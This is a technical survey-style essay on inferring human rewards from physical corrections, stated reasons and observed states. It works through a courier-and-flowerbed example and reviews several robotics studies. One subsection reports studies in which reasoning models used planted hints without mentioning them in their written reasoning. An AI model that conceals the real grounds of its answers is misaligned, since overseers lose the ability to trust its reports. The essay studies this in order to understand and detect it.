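It can be hard to tell which kind of effect a robot has observed. Someone pushing its arm for the first time may be surprised when the cup tips, but after ten minutes they probably expect it and push anyway. If they straighten the cup afterwards, they presumably dislike the tilt, whether or not they foresaw it. If they leave it tilted, they may not have noticed, not care, or think fixing it isn't worth the effort. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) proposes using the moment when a person intervenes to help infer their goal. Timing might also help show whether they foresaw the tilt, since someone who planned to straighten the cup can start at once, while someone surprised needs a moment to react, but this is speculative. Asking the person is more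 direct, and in *QuickLAP* (2025) adding language to physical corrections more than halved the error in the learned weights.

### Corrections that only make sense together

A person correcting a robot sometimes has to make one thing worse to fix another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies two robot arms carrying a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and the person then has to push the other arm to restore the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push without considering the second will conclude that the shape of the bag isn't important.

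Li and colleagues first describe squeezing the bag as something a person might do inadvertently, but later as part of the best correction available. They do not report whether their participants noticed the squeeze. For anyone who did, it was a foreseen side effect, because they would still have pushed if the other arm had moved in step and kept the bag in shape.

Their method scores a whole sequence of pushes under each candidate set of weights. It adds up the reward of the trajectory after every push, with less emphasis on earlier ones, and subtracts the person's effort. Call this score $D(\theta)$, and let $D^*(\theta)$ be the highest score that any sequence of the same number of pushes could have reached under those weights. Then

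$$P(\text{pushes} \mid \theta) \approx e^{D(\theta) - D^*(\theta)}.$$

A cost that nobody could have avoided lowers both scores equally, so it doesn't count against the weights that make it a cost.

In a simplified case, reaching the correct side is worth 1 unit. The first push achieves this but squeezes the bag by 0.4, and the second push only restores the bag. Each push subtracts 0.1 units for effort, and earlier pushes count as much as later ones. The person could have skipped the second push. The robot starts by treating three possible weights on squeezing as equally likely.

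| Weight on squeezing | Probability after the first push, compared only with the plan | Probability after both pushes, compared with the best sequence |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| $0$ | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| $+1$ | 0.47 | 0.24 |

If we compare only the first push with the robot's plan, the person seems to like squeezed bags. The two pushes together suggest that the person minded the squeeze. The person couldn't avoid it but chose to make the second push, and only someone who minded the squeeze had a good reason to do that.

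Nine people tried the grocery task five times each, and the robot had to identify the correct reward from three candidates. It chose correctly 82% of the time when it used the sequence of corrections, 53% when it used only the final trajectory, and 31%, about as well as guessing, when it treated each push as independent. In a simpler online test with 15 participants, using only the final trajectory worked about as well as using the sequence when there was one simulated robot to correct, but much worse when there were two.

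This result carries over best to foreseen effects, since it doesn't require the squeeze to be a mistake. But the robot had only three candidate rewards, and the correct one was always among them. The inference about squeezing also relied on a second push that could repair the damage. If the first push had crushed the eggs, the person couldn't have shown afterwards that they minded.

### Pushes that no known feature explains

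Both rules from Losey and colleagues assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person is trying to change. Suppose it has one for the cup's distance to the table but none for the cup's angle. Someone twists the arm to straighten the cup and happens to move the cup closer to the table. Even under the one-at-a-time rule, the robot would wrongly infer that the person wanted the cup closer to the table, because distance is the only feature it can update.

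Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, look at how efficient the push was. If the person wanted only the changes that the robot can measure, they should have produced them without much wasted effort. The robot finds the smallest push $u^*$ that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push $u$, and estimates

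$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and $\lambda$ is the cost of effort. This is the $\beta$ of the noisily rational model, but the robot estimates it from each push. Take $k = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, and suppose that only downward force brings the cup nearer the table. A push of 1 unit down and 0.5 sideways gives $\hat\beta = 1/0.25 = 4$, so the person was probably trying to lower the cup. A push of 1 unit down and 3 sideways gives $\hat\beta = 1/9 \approx 0.11$, which suggests they wanted something else.

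The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that its known features explain the push, and multiplies the usual update by that probability. If the probability is 0.1, a change of 0.6 in closeness raises the weight by 0.03 instead of 0.3. To calibrate this, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from twelve people whose instructions were known, then varied which features the robot had. The estimates of $\beta$ were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature.

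In a further study, twelve people corrected either the height or the angle of a cup, with and without the relevant feature in the robot's reward. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated $\beta$ stayed significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that treated every push as fully reliable. The two did equally well when the feature was included. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated $\beta$, but did not rate it significantly higher for understanding what they wanted. Giving less weight to a push keeps the robot from learning something unintended, but the robot still lacks the feature it needs to learn what the person meant.

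Because people often change several features by accident, Bobu and colleagues estimate $\beta$ separately for each known feature. This could also help with side effects that the person foresees and accepts. Pressing down on the arm is an inefficient way to tip a cup, even for someone who knows that it will tip, so the robot would barely change its weight on tilt. It would not learn to prefer tilted cups, but it also would not learn how much tilt the person was willing to accept.

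A low $\hat\beta$ can also mean that the person is bad at pushing robots, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from a missing feature. A high $\hat\beta$ can also be misleading. In a related test, they asked people to guide the arm through a whole movement while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from a person, but some of the movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that people were trying to avoid the laptop. A robot with no feature for light would probably make the same kind of mistake about the woman who cut her hedge to let in light, because she cut efficiently.

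## Using stated reasons as evidence

The woman who cut her hedge could have told the robot, "I did it to let in more light." The robot would have learned about a feature it lacked and how she saw the job. In Anscombe's terms, she would have given the description under which she acted intentionally, which no recording of the cutting contains.

Stated reasons can also help when the learner has the right features but they always occur together. In the garden where the only way in crosses the flowerbed, the dutiful courier and the vandal both set out on 88% of mornings, so the learner can't tell them apart by watching. Suppose somebody asks each man why he is going. The dutiful courier answers "To deliver a parcel" 90% of the time. The vandal gives the same answer 60% of the time, because it is true, though incomplete, and otherwise admits that he is after the flowers. If the learner starts at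 even odds and hears the parcel answer, it raises the probability that the man is the dutiful courier to 0.60.

For a trajectory $\xi$ and an utterance $u$, the calculation is

$$P(\xi, u \mid \theta) = P(\xi \mid \theta)\, P(u \mid \xi, \theta).$$

The first factor is the same for both men, so the answer helps only because the second factor differs. To work out the second factor, the learner needs a model of how people choose what to say.

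### Instructions, descriptions and reasons

Three kinds of statement enter the likelihood differently: an instruction ("Take the path"), a description of what matters ("A trampled bed is as bad as two lost minutes"), and a reason given afterwards ("I was in a hurry").

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared instructions with descriptions. In their set-up, a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, so it works as part of a policy. A description gives the value of one property, for example that blue is worth $-2$, so it is a fact about the reward. The guide scores each possible utterance by how well the tourist will do with it:

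$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}}(u) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{later}}(u).$$

The horizon, $H$, is the number of choices the tourist will make using the advice. The guide picks an utterance $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U(u)}$, which is the noisily rational choice model applied to speech. A learner can infer the guide's rewards from the advice, but the result depends on the horizon.

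Suppose the courier with $w = -2$ is directing a robot at the second house, where the path takes 5 minutes and crossing the bed takes 4. He says, "Take the path." If he is thinking only of this house and always gives the better instruction, the learner can conclude that $-5 \ge -4 + w$, so $w \le -1$. But suppose the learner assumes that he also wants the robot to obey at three more houses, where the path takes 7 minutes. Then

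$$-5 - 7 - 7 - 7 \ge 4(-4 + w), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w \le -2.5,$$

and the learner has ruled out his true weight by reading too much into a remark about one garden.

Sumers and colleagues collected 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 people playing the guide. Nearly all of them used both instructions and descriptions, favouring instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. A learner that inferred the horizon along with the rewards earned an average of 0.94 on later choices, compared with 0.79 for one that took the advice literally. Learners that assumed a fixed horizon also did worse.

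Many remarks are partly instruction and partly description. Someone who asks a booking agent for "the JetBlue flight" is picking out a flight and also hinting at a liking for JetBlue. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, model this as a mixture:

$$P(u \mid \theta) = \alpha\, P_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta) + (1 - \alpha)\, P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta).$$

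The first term is the probability of saying $u$ to get the best available option, and the second is the probability of saying it to describe the reward. If the JetBlue flight is expensive, a learner using only the first term may conclude that the customer likes expensive flights. The second term corrects this, because a customer who liked expensive flights would probably have mentioned the price. Price may still matter to the customer, though less than the airline does.

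The model was tested on a game in which one player saw weights on eight flight features and asked another player to book a flight. After each request, the learner chose from new sets of three flights. It picked the best flight 52.8% of the time using only the first term, 57.8% using only the second and 59.1% using both. A learner that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others scored 60.2%. Speakers tended to mention the features with the most extreme weights, while the flights they asked for gave some evidence about every feature.

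When a person gives a reason after acting, the learner already knows what they did. Words that only identify the action therefore add nothing, and all the new information comes from how the reason depends on the reward. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) model this dependence in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* in order to generate artificial reasons. They calculate how much each feature contributed to the chosen option's advantage over the rejected one, and make the probability of naming a feature proportional to the exponential of its contribution.

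In the original garden, crossing gains the courier 3 units in time and $w$ units from trampling. He therefore gives time as his reason with probability

$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + e^{w}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3 - w)}}.$$

| Weight on trampling | Crosses | Says "I was in a hurry" after crossing | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 73% | 99% | 73% |
| $0$ | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| $+2$ | 99% | 73% | 73% |

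A courier who dislikes the damage is less likely to cross but more likely to give time as his reason when he does, and the two effects cancel exactly. Crossings explained this way therefore don't help a learner decide between $-2$ and $+2$, however many it observes. Including the reason is still an improvement, because a learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ no longer becomes more confident with every crossing that the courier is a vandal, though the evidence now mildly favours a courier who doesn't care about the damage.

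### Masked IRL

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use language to decide which parts of a demonstration a robot should ignore. Their robot arm carries a mug across a table near a laptop and a person. At each moment the learner receives 19 numbers: the position and rotation of the robot's hand, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table. A movement that keeps away from the laptop may also happen to stay near the person, and with few demonstrations the learner can easily reward staying near the person instead.

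The method has three steps.

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers. It marks each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop and drops the rest.
2. The learner fits a reward to the demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL, with a penalty for being sensitive to anything that the mask dropped.
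3. If the instruction is vague, a second language model, GPT-5, first rewrites it. It compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and looks for a clearer command that explains the difference.

The penalty in the second step works by disturbing one irrelevant number at a time. If $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to number $j$, and $m^{(j)}$ is that number's entry in the mask, the penalty for a movement $\tau$ with instruction $\ell$ is

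$$\sum_{s \in \tau} \sum_{j} \big(1 - m^{(j)}\big)\,\big|\, r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|.$$

The learner minimises the usual IRL loss plus $\lambda$ times the average of this penalty. If it instead set the irrelevant numbers to zero, a mistake in the mask would permanently hide information. With a penalty, strong evidence in the demonstrations can still override an incorrect mask.

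In the simulated tests, the researchers gave each of five features, such as distance from the laptop or the angle of the mug, a weight of $-1$, 0 or $+1$. Excluding the case where all weights are zero leaves 242 possible preferences. They scored a learned reward by how often it picked the better of two new movements. A comparison method that read the instruction but had no mask needed up to 4.7 times as much data to do as well as the masked method. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked with perfect masks but did poorly with masks from the language model.

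To test vague instructions, the researchers deleted either the object, leaving "Stay close", or the relation, leaving "Table". GPT-5 recovered the intended command 76.4% of the time. They then compared the masks with the correct ones. Precision is the share of numbers marked relevant that really were relevant, recall is the share of relevant numbers that were marked relevant, and F1 combines the two.

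| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

These masks erred mostly by keeping something irrelevant. For side effects, that is safer than dropping something relevant, because the demonstrations can still correct it. Clarifying the instruction removed many of these errors but slightly lowered recall, so the masks dropped a little more of what mattered.

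Two experts guided a real robot arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to choose among test movements and measured regret, which is how far the chosen movement fell short of the best one available. Average regret was 59.4% lower with perfect masks and 44.8% lower with masks from the language model than with the method that had no mask.

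These gains are large, but they come from people who had nothing to hide or forget. In the test of vague instructions, each simulated person cared about a single feature, so they had no second concern to leave out. In the test on the real robot, the experts acted out preferences the researchers had given them.

### Explaining the difference from another trajectory

The comparison with a shortest path builds on *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), which uses a language model to find features that the learner lacks. The robot computes the best trajectory under its current reward. The language model compares this trajectory with the human demonstration and proposes one feature that would explain what the person did better. It then writes code to measure the feature, IRL fits new weights, and the cycle repeats until the robot's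 trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

This could help the gardening robot. Its current reward gives it no reason to cut the hedge, so a language model comparing the cut hedge with the uncut one might well suggest light as the reason. It might also suggest the view, because its explanation comes from its assumptions about what people usually want, not from the woman. Peng, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only where those assumptions match the desired behaviour.

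In simulated tests, a score of 1 meant the best possible trajectory and 0 the worst. When a robot arm had to move a mug without passing over a laptop, the method scored 0.90, while a language model that proposed all the features at once, without seeing a comparison, scored 0.53. But when the task was to keep away from a person, the method scored 0.66, no better than the 0.67 of a language model that wrote the whole reward by itself. The researchers also used the true features to decide when to stop the cycle, which a robot learning from a real person couldn't do.

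Both methods depend on the demonstration differing from something, so they can reveal bad effects that a person went out of their way to avoid, but not those they accepted. At the second house, the courier with $w = -2$ takes the 5-minute path although crossing the flowerbed would take 4. A language model comparing his route with the quickest one would probably mention the flowerbed, because avoiding it is the obvious difference. In the original garden he crosses the flowerbed, which *is* the quickest route, so there is no difference to explain, and a robot that only minimises time already reproduces his behaviour.

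### Costs that nobody mentions

After crossing in the original garden, the courier with $w = -2$ says, "I was in a hurry." Suppose the robot treats this statement like an instruction in Masked IRL. The language model marks minutes as relevant and trampled flowers as irrelevant, and the learner is then penalized whenever adding trampled flowers changes the reward.

If the noise averages half a bed, the penalty for a single state is $\lambda |w| / 2$. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 in simulation and to 1 on the real robot. Even with $\lambda = 1$, raising $w$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the loss, while raising it without limit would improve the log-likelihood of one crossing by less than 0.05. Lowering $w$ below 0 makes both terms worse. The learner therefore learns $w = 0$, and at the second house the robot walks over flowers that the courier would have gone around.

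The mask has done some good, because a robot that had learned a positive weight might go out of its way to trample things, and a robot with $w = 0$ doesn't. The reward in Masked IRL also depends on the instruction, so a courier who says "Mind the flowers" at the next house can still get a different mask, but someone has to give that instruction.

Other methods make the same inference from what people leave out. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asks people to compare two options and describe the features that mattered. The method treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant, and creates extra training data by swapping that feature's values between the options. The courier preferred 4 minutes with a trampled bed to 7 minutes without one and mentioned only the time, so the learner adds a made-up comparison in which he prefers 4 minutes without a trampled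 bed to 7 minutes with one.

He really would prefer that, as it happens, so nothing in the data is false. But under the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$, the two comparisons together have probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3 + w)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(3 - w)}},$$

which is highest at $w = 0$. It is also the expression behind the last column of the earlier table. Peng, Sun and colleagues chose this form of the inference because it is cautious: the feature is irrelevant to this choice, between these values. A bolder version would let an irrelevant feature take any value at all. It could add the claim that the courier prefers 4 minutes and three trampled beds to 7 minutes and none, which is wrong, since he scores them at $-10$ and $-7$.

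Asking people for descriptions clearly helps when they mention everything. In a study with 36 participants, rewards learned from both descriptions and comparisons were more accurate than those learned from comparisons alone, particularly when few features mattered. Participants who gave descriptions did not take significantly longer.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues offer a strict and a looser way to treat what a reason leaves out. Their method represents trajectories and reasons as vectors, and splits each trajectory's reward into a part that lies along the stated reason and a remainder. The strict version pushes the remainders of the two options to be equal, which for the courier means $w = 0$. The looser version only requires that the stated reason account for more of the preference than the remainder does. For the courier's single choice, its loss is also lowest at $w = 0$, but it favours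 that value only weakly. Taking the path once at the second house would favour $w = -2$ over $w = 0$ more strongly than four hurried crossings favour $w = 0$ over $w = -2$.

The strict version did best when the stated reason fully explained the choice. In one set of simulated tasks, the robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. After the researchers swapped the colours, a learner given no reasons got 54% of comparisons right. With the reason "the cube is larger", the strict version got 82% right and the looser one 63%. In later tests, where several things varied at once and the reasons differed, the looser version usually did as well or better. These later tests are closer to the situation of a person with several concerns.

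A learner can also use stated reasons without drawing any conclusion from the reasons people don't give. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, had people compare pairs of robot movements and tick reasons such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". One network learns to predict both the preference and the ticks. An unticked box lowers the predicted chance that someone will give that reason, but it doesn't force the feature's weight towards zero. In simulation, the robot reached its goal without a collision 77.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a robot that had no human feedback, so the gain may not be due to the reasons. The boxes also list only things in favour of the preferred movement, so the courier couldn't use them to record what he gave up.

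#### What silence can mean

The courier may leave the flowers out of his explanation because he doesn't care about them, because he is ashamed of trampling them, or because he assumes everyone knows that people don't like trampling flowers. Suppose the learner considers these three kinds of courier equally likely, and estimates how often each would mention the damage with regret when asked about the crossing.

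| Courier | Says he is sorry about the flowers | Probability after he says it | Probability after he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes trampling | 30% | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Doesn't care | 5% | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Likes trampling | 10% | 0.22 | 0.35 |

An apology doubles the probability that he minds. Silence lowers it only from 0.33 to 0.27, because most people who mind also say nothing. Applying a mask amounts to treating the same silence as proof that he doesn't mind.

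A rule that reads silence as indifference may be most wrong about the harms that people most agree in wanting to avoid, because people who share most of their values gain nothing by repeating them. Someone who asks for coffee doesn't add that the waiter shouldn't push other customers over on the way. In the mushroom experiment, by contrast, the imagined tourist starts with no idea what any property is worth, so a guide has good reason to mention the important ones. Lin and colleagues found that speakers mention their most extreme weights, but in their game the weights were chosen at random and the other player had no way of guessing them.

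The robot can ask about what the courier left out, but its question also directs his attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* assumes that a person asked about certain features pays only loose attention to the rest. The same caution applies to verbal answers. If someone asks the courier about flowers and he talks only about them, his failure to mention the gardener's newly seeded lawn means very little.

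### Whether people know and report their reasons

So far we have assumed that the courier knows why he crossed. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often don't know why they act as they do. In one of their studies, shoppers judged four pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general ideas about why people choose things, much as an onlooker would.

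Later writers have narrowed this conclusion. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly well what they are attending to while they do a task, but less reliably explain causes afterwards. Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested in 2014 that the shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and preferred the latest pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. Position would then have affected the choice only through those comparisons, and shoppers who said they had judged the quality would have been partly right.

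An experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) is harder to explain away. They had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they readily explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing details found only in the face they had rejected.

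For a courier, this suggests asking him on the doorstep what he was thinking, for instance whether he noticed the flowers. He can probably report whether he noticed them, but people are bad at judging how much something like that influenced them.

He may also know his real reason but prefer to give a more acceptable one. Melvin Snyder, Robert Kleck and colleagues (1979) invited people to watch a film in one of two places, one of which was next to a person wearing a leg brace. Participants sat beside this person much more often when both places showed the same film than when the films differed. A preference about films apparently gave them an acceptable excuse for keeping away. A vandal can likewise excuse crossing the bed by saying, truthfully, that it saves three minutes.

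A learner can allow for this by including insincere answers in the likelihood. Suppose that after ten crossings it assigns probability 0.25 to dislike ($w = -1$) and 0.75 to liking ($w = +1$). The courier then says, "I hate treading on flowers." A sincere courier says this half the time if he dislikes treading on flowers and never if he likes it. An insincere one says it half the time whatever he feels. If 80% of couriers are sincere, the probability of dislike rises to 0.63. If only 40% are, it rises to 0.36.

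The experiments on learning from language give little help in choosing that percentage. Sumers and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Peng, Sun and colleagues all gave participants a reward function and asked them to communicate it. This let the researchers check what the learner inferred, but the results show how well people convey preferences they have just read, not how well they know their own. The guides did prefer true descriptions even where an exaggeration would have earned the tourist more, which is mildly encouraging, though they had no embarrassing reasons to hide. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, who generated their reasons artificially, say that their method assumes reliable ones.

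#### When the demonstrator is a language model

A learner may also want to infer the aims of language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested how reliable this reasoning is. They added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours one answer, and looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

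A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, but Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models have much more trouble concealing their reasoning on tasks too hard to do without it. This is only partly reassuring about side effects, because a model may need to write out the steps to its goal but can disregard a side effect without mentioning it. Its written reasoning is therefore probably better evidence of its goals and the means it chose than of the side effects it tolerates.

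### Checking a reason against behaviour

A reason implies something about what the person would do in other circumstances. If the courier crossed only because he was in a hurry, he should take the path once the gate shortens it to 4 minutes, as in the counterfactual test of intention. The learner can use his answer to choose which of the many possible changes to try first. The experiment with the films worked the same way, by removing the excuse and seeing whether the behaviour continued.

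*RewardExplainer* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model rewrite an answer to remove one named quality and leave unrelated content unchanged. An investigator can then check whether the person still prefers the answer. If someone says they preferred an answer for its politeness, but still prefers it with the politeness removed, then politeness did not decide their preference. The prompt also lets the language model decline when no suitable edit is possible, which will often be the right response for qualities that are present throughout a text.

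Ordinary records can rule out some claims without an experiment. Suppose the courier says that he would walk ten extra minutes to spare a flowerbed, which would make $w$ about $-10$. He crossed one to save three minutes, so if he knew the flowers were there and chose the better option, $w$ is at least $-3$ and he is exaggerating. If he says only that he minds a little, his claim is consistent with the log. A learner that believes him can combine his statement, which implies $w < 0$, with the lower bound from the crossing to conclude that $-3 \le w < 0$.

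The learner can also predict each new choice twice, once using the courier's stated reasons and once ignoring them, and rely on his reasons more if they improve the predictions. This only works when the two predictions differ, and they never differ in the garden where the only way in crosses the bed. His stated reasons would be most useful in that garden, but the learner can't check them until he delivers somewhere else.

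## Checking whether a tolerated cost has been learned as a value

Any of these methods can leave a learner with the wrong sign for a side effect, so somebody should check the learned reward before a robot acts on it. The usual test is whether the reward predicts choices the learner didn't train on, but a reward can predict every one of those choices and still assign a positive value to a side effect that the demonstrator only tolerated.

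In the garden where the only way in crosses the flowerbed, the learner gave deliveries and trampling a weight of 3 each, although the dutiful courier's weights were 10 for deliveries and $-4$ for trampling. Both rewards predict his behavior there equally well. Suppose a robot with the learned reward starts work on a street with many flowerbeds, where each extra bed it tramples adds a minute to the trip.

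| Extra beds trampled | Learned reward | Courier's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3 + 3 - 4 = 2$ | $10 - 4 - 4 = 2$ |
| 1 | $4$ | $-3$ |
| 5 | $12$ | $-23$ |
| 20 | $42$ | $-98$ |

The two rewards agree when there are no extra beds, as in every recorded trip. Trampling extra beds doesn't bring the robot closer to a door, but a robot that maximises the learned reward will trample as many as it can reach, and a more capable robot will reach more.

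### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of failure in simulated robots. The learner worked from comparisons between pairs of movements instead of demonstrations. The researchers took a program that did each task well and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, which gave them 324 movements of varying quality. A simulated person with a known reward compared all 52,326 pairs, and a neural network learned a reward that predicted the answers. The researchers tested the learned reward on 1,770 comparisons between other movements, then trained a new program to maximise it.

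| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks the learned reward scored the bad behaviour above that of the program trained on the true reward, so poor training of the new program doesn't explain these results. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the bad behaviour 45.0 and the other behaviour 3.4, while the true reward gave them $-42.7$ and $-5.6$.

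The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recorded movements, faster joint speeds were correlated with slightly higher reward, and spinning produced speeds far outside the recorded range. The feeding robot moved its spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In most recordings the spoon had approached from the front, so the learned reward favored movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth.

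Joint speed is only a correlate of success, since the true reward doesn't depend on it. Effort is a tolerated cost in the reaching task, because the true reward penalises it at both joints but the arm has to exert some to reach anything. Even after more than fifty thousand comparisons, the learned reward penalised effort at one joint and rewarded it at the other at nearly every moment.

Tien and colleagues then varied the learner's inputs. Removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, helped the reaching arm almost in proportion to the number removed. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward. Likewise, an engineer can't correct the sign a learner gives to a tolerated cost by deleting the input, because a robot that can't see flowers will trample them whenever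 that saves time.

The robots behaved much worse when the comparisons contained mistakes, although such errors can help a learner in theory. The simulated person followed the noisily rational choice model and gave wrong answers less than 3% of the time. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers, and some rewards with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

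Hiding something the person cared about had the largest effect. The feeding robot succeeded 97% of the time when the learner could see what happened to the food, but only 4% when it couldn't, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so this information wasn't needed to do the task, but the learner needed it to infer what the task was. A learner with no feature for light would have the same problem with the woman who cut her hedge.

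### A remedy that reuses old records

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, looked for a way to reduce reward confusion when the learner can ask new questions about existing records but can't collect more records. In three of their six tasks, an agent crosses a grid carrying a glass of water, which ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Agents that stop at the goal finish with still water, so a learner may reward still water, which the agent can get by standing anywhere. In the other three tasks, the goal had a typical position or colour in 90% of the training environments but not in the tests.

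Their method repeats three steps:

1. Pick the recorded run whose rank would most reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward.
2. Have a person compare it with runs already in a ranked list until its place is clear.
3. Work out from its place how it compares with every other run on the list, and retrain the reward on all those comparisons.

A few answers therefore yield many comparisons. The figures below are average true returns, with standard deviations in brackets, for the method and for standard preference learning when both used the same number of questions.

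| Task | Standard method | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Empty grid, with water | 12.9 (8.2) | 18.1 (2.2) |
| Moving obstacles, with water | 7.2 (6.6) | 11.8 (2.8) |
| Lava, with water | 8.7 (12.8) | 17.7 (2.0) |
| Lava, goal usually in one place | 3.5 (1.3) | 7.2 (2.2) |
| Fetch a key, usually yellow | 10.6 (2.9) | 11.5 (1.2) |
| Go to a door, usually the upper one | 1.6 (0.3) | 1.7 (0.5) |

The standard method's results vary so much because it learned the right goal in some runs and the wrong one in others. Using the ranked list made that mistake less common. But there were only five runs per task, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also kept errors in the answers rare, although a single wrong answer could misplace a run in the list and spoil many of the comparisons derived from it.

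Asking better questions about the records can't make up for a lack of variety in them. Ranking helps in the glass of water example if some recorded agent stopped short of the goal. Chen and colleagues included moving obstacles partly for this reason. In the example of the garden with only one way in, even a perfect ranking of the courier's trips wouldn't separate his two weights.

### Damage that people live with

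A robot may have no record of people's behaviour and be able to observe only the place where they have been living. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings partly to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking round it.

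The method assumes that a person called Alice has acted for some number of steps under the noisily rational choice model. It then finds the weights $\theta$ that make the observed state $s_0$ most probable, adding up every past that could have led to it:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid \theta).$$

In a simulated room with an unbroken vase, the method gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot walked around the vase even though its instructions mentioned only a door. The method works well for harms that people avoided. It has more difficulty with harms they accepted, because the state contains the damage but not the reason for it.

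Suppose the courier has made five deliveries in the original garden, where he could have used the 7-minute path. Assume also that a trampled bed stays trampled. With $\beta = 1$, the robot finds the following when it arrives.

| Weight on trampling | Probability that the bed is intact | Probability that it is trampled |
|---|---|---|
| $-6$ | 78% | 22% |
| $-2$ | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| $+2$ | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

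An intact bed is strong evidence that the courier minds trampling it a great deal. A trampled bed is evidence against $w = -6$ but hardly distinguishes $w = -2$ from $w = +2$. Even a courier with $w = -6$, who goes round the bed on 95% of mornings, will have trampled it after fifty deliveries with a probability of about 91%, since one lapse is enough. The robot would therefore learn less and less from a trampled bed about how much he minds as deliveries accumulate. By contrast, Shah and colleagues found that an unbroken vase gave more evidence that Alice cared about it the longer she was assumed to have lived with it.

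Two simulations show how the method can infer a preference about something people only used. Alice's routes to her door usually crossed a carpet, so the method gave standing on carpet a small positive weight. That weight fell to slightly below zero when the robot was unsure where Alice had started and considered more routes. In the other simulation, a toy train needed a battery, and one of the two spare batteries was gone. The method inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she didn't want batteries, because the two explanations for the missing battery were almost impossible to tell apart.

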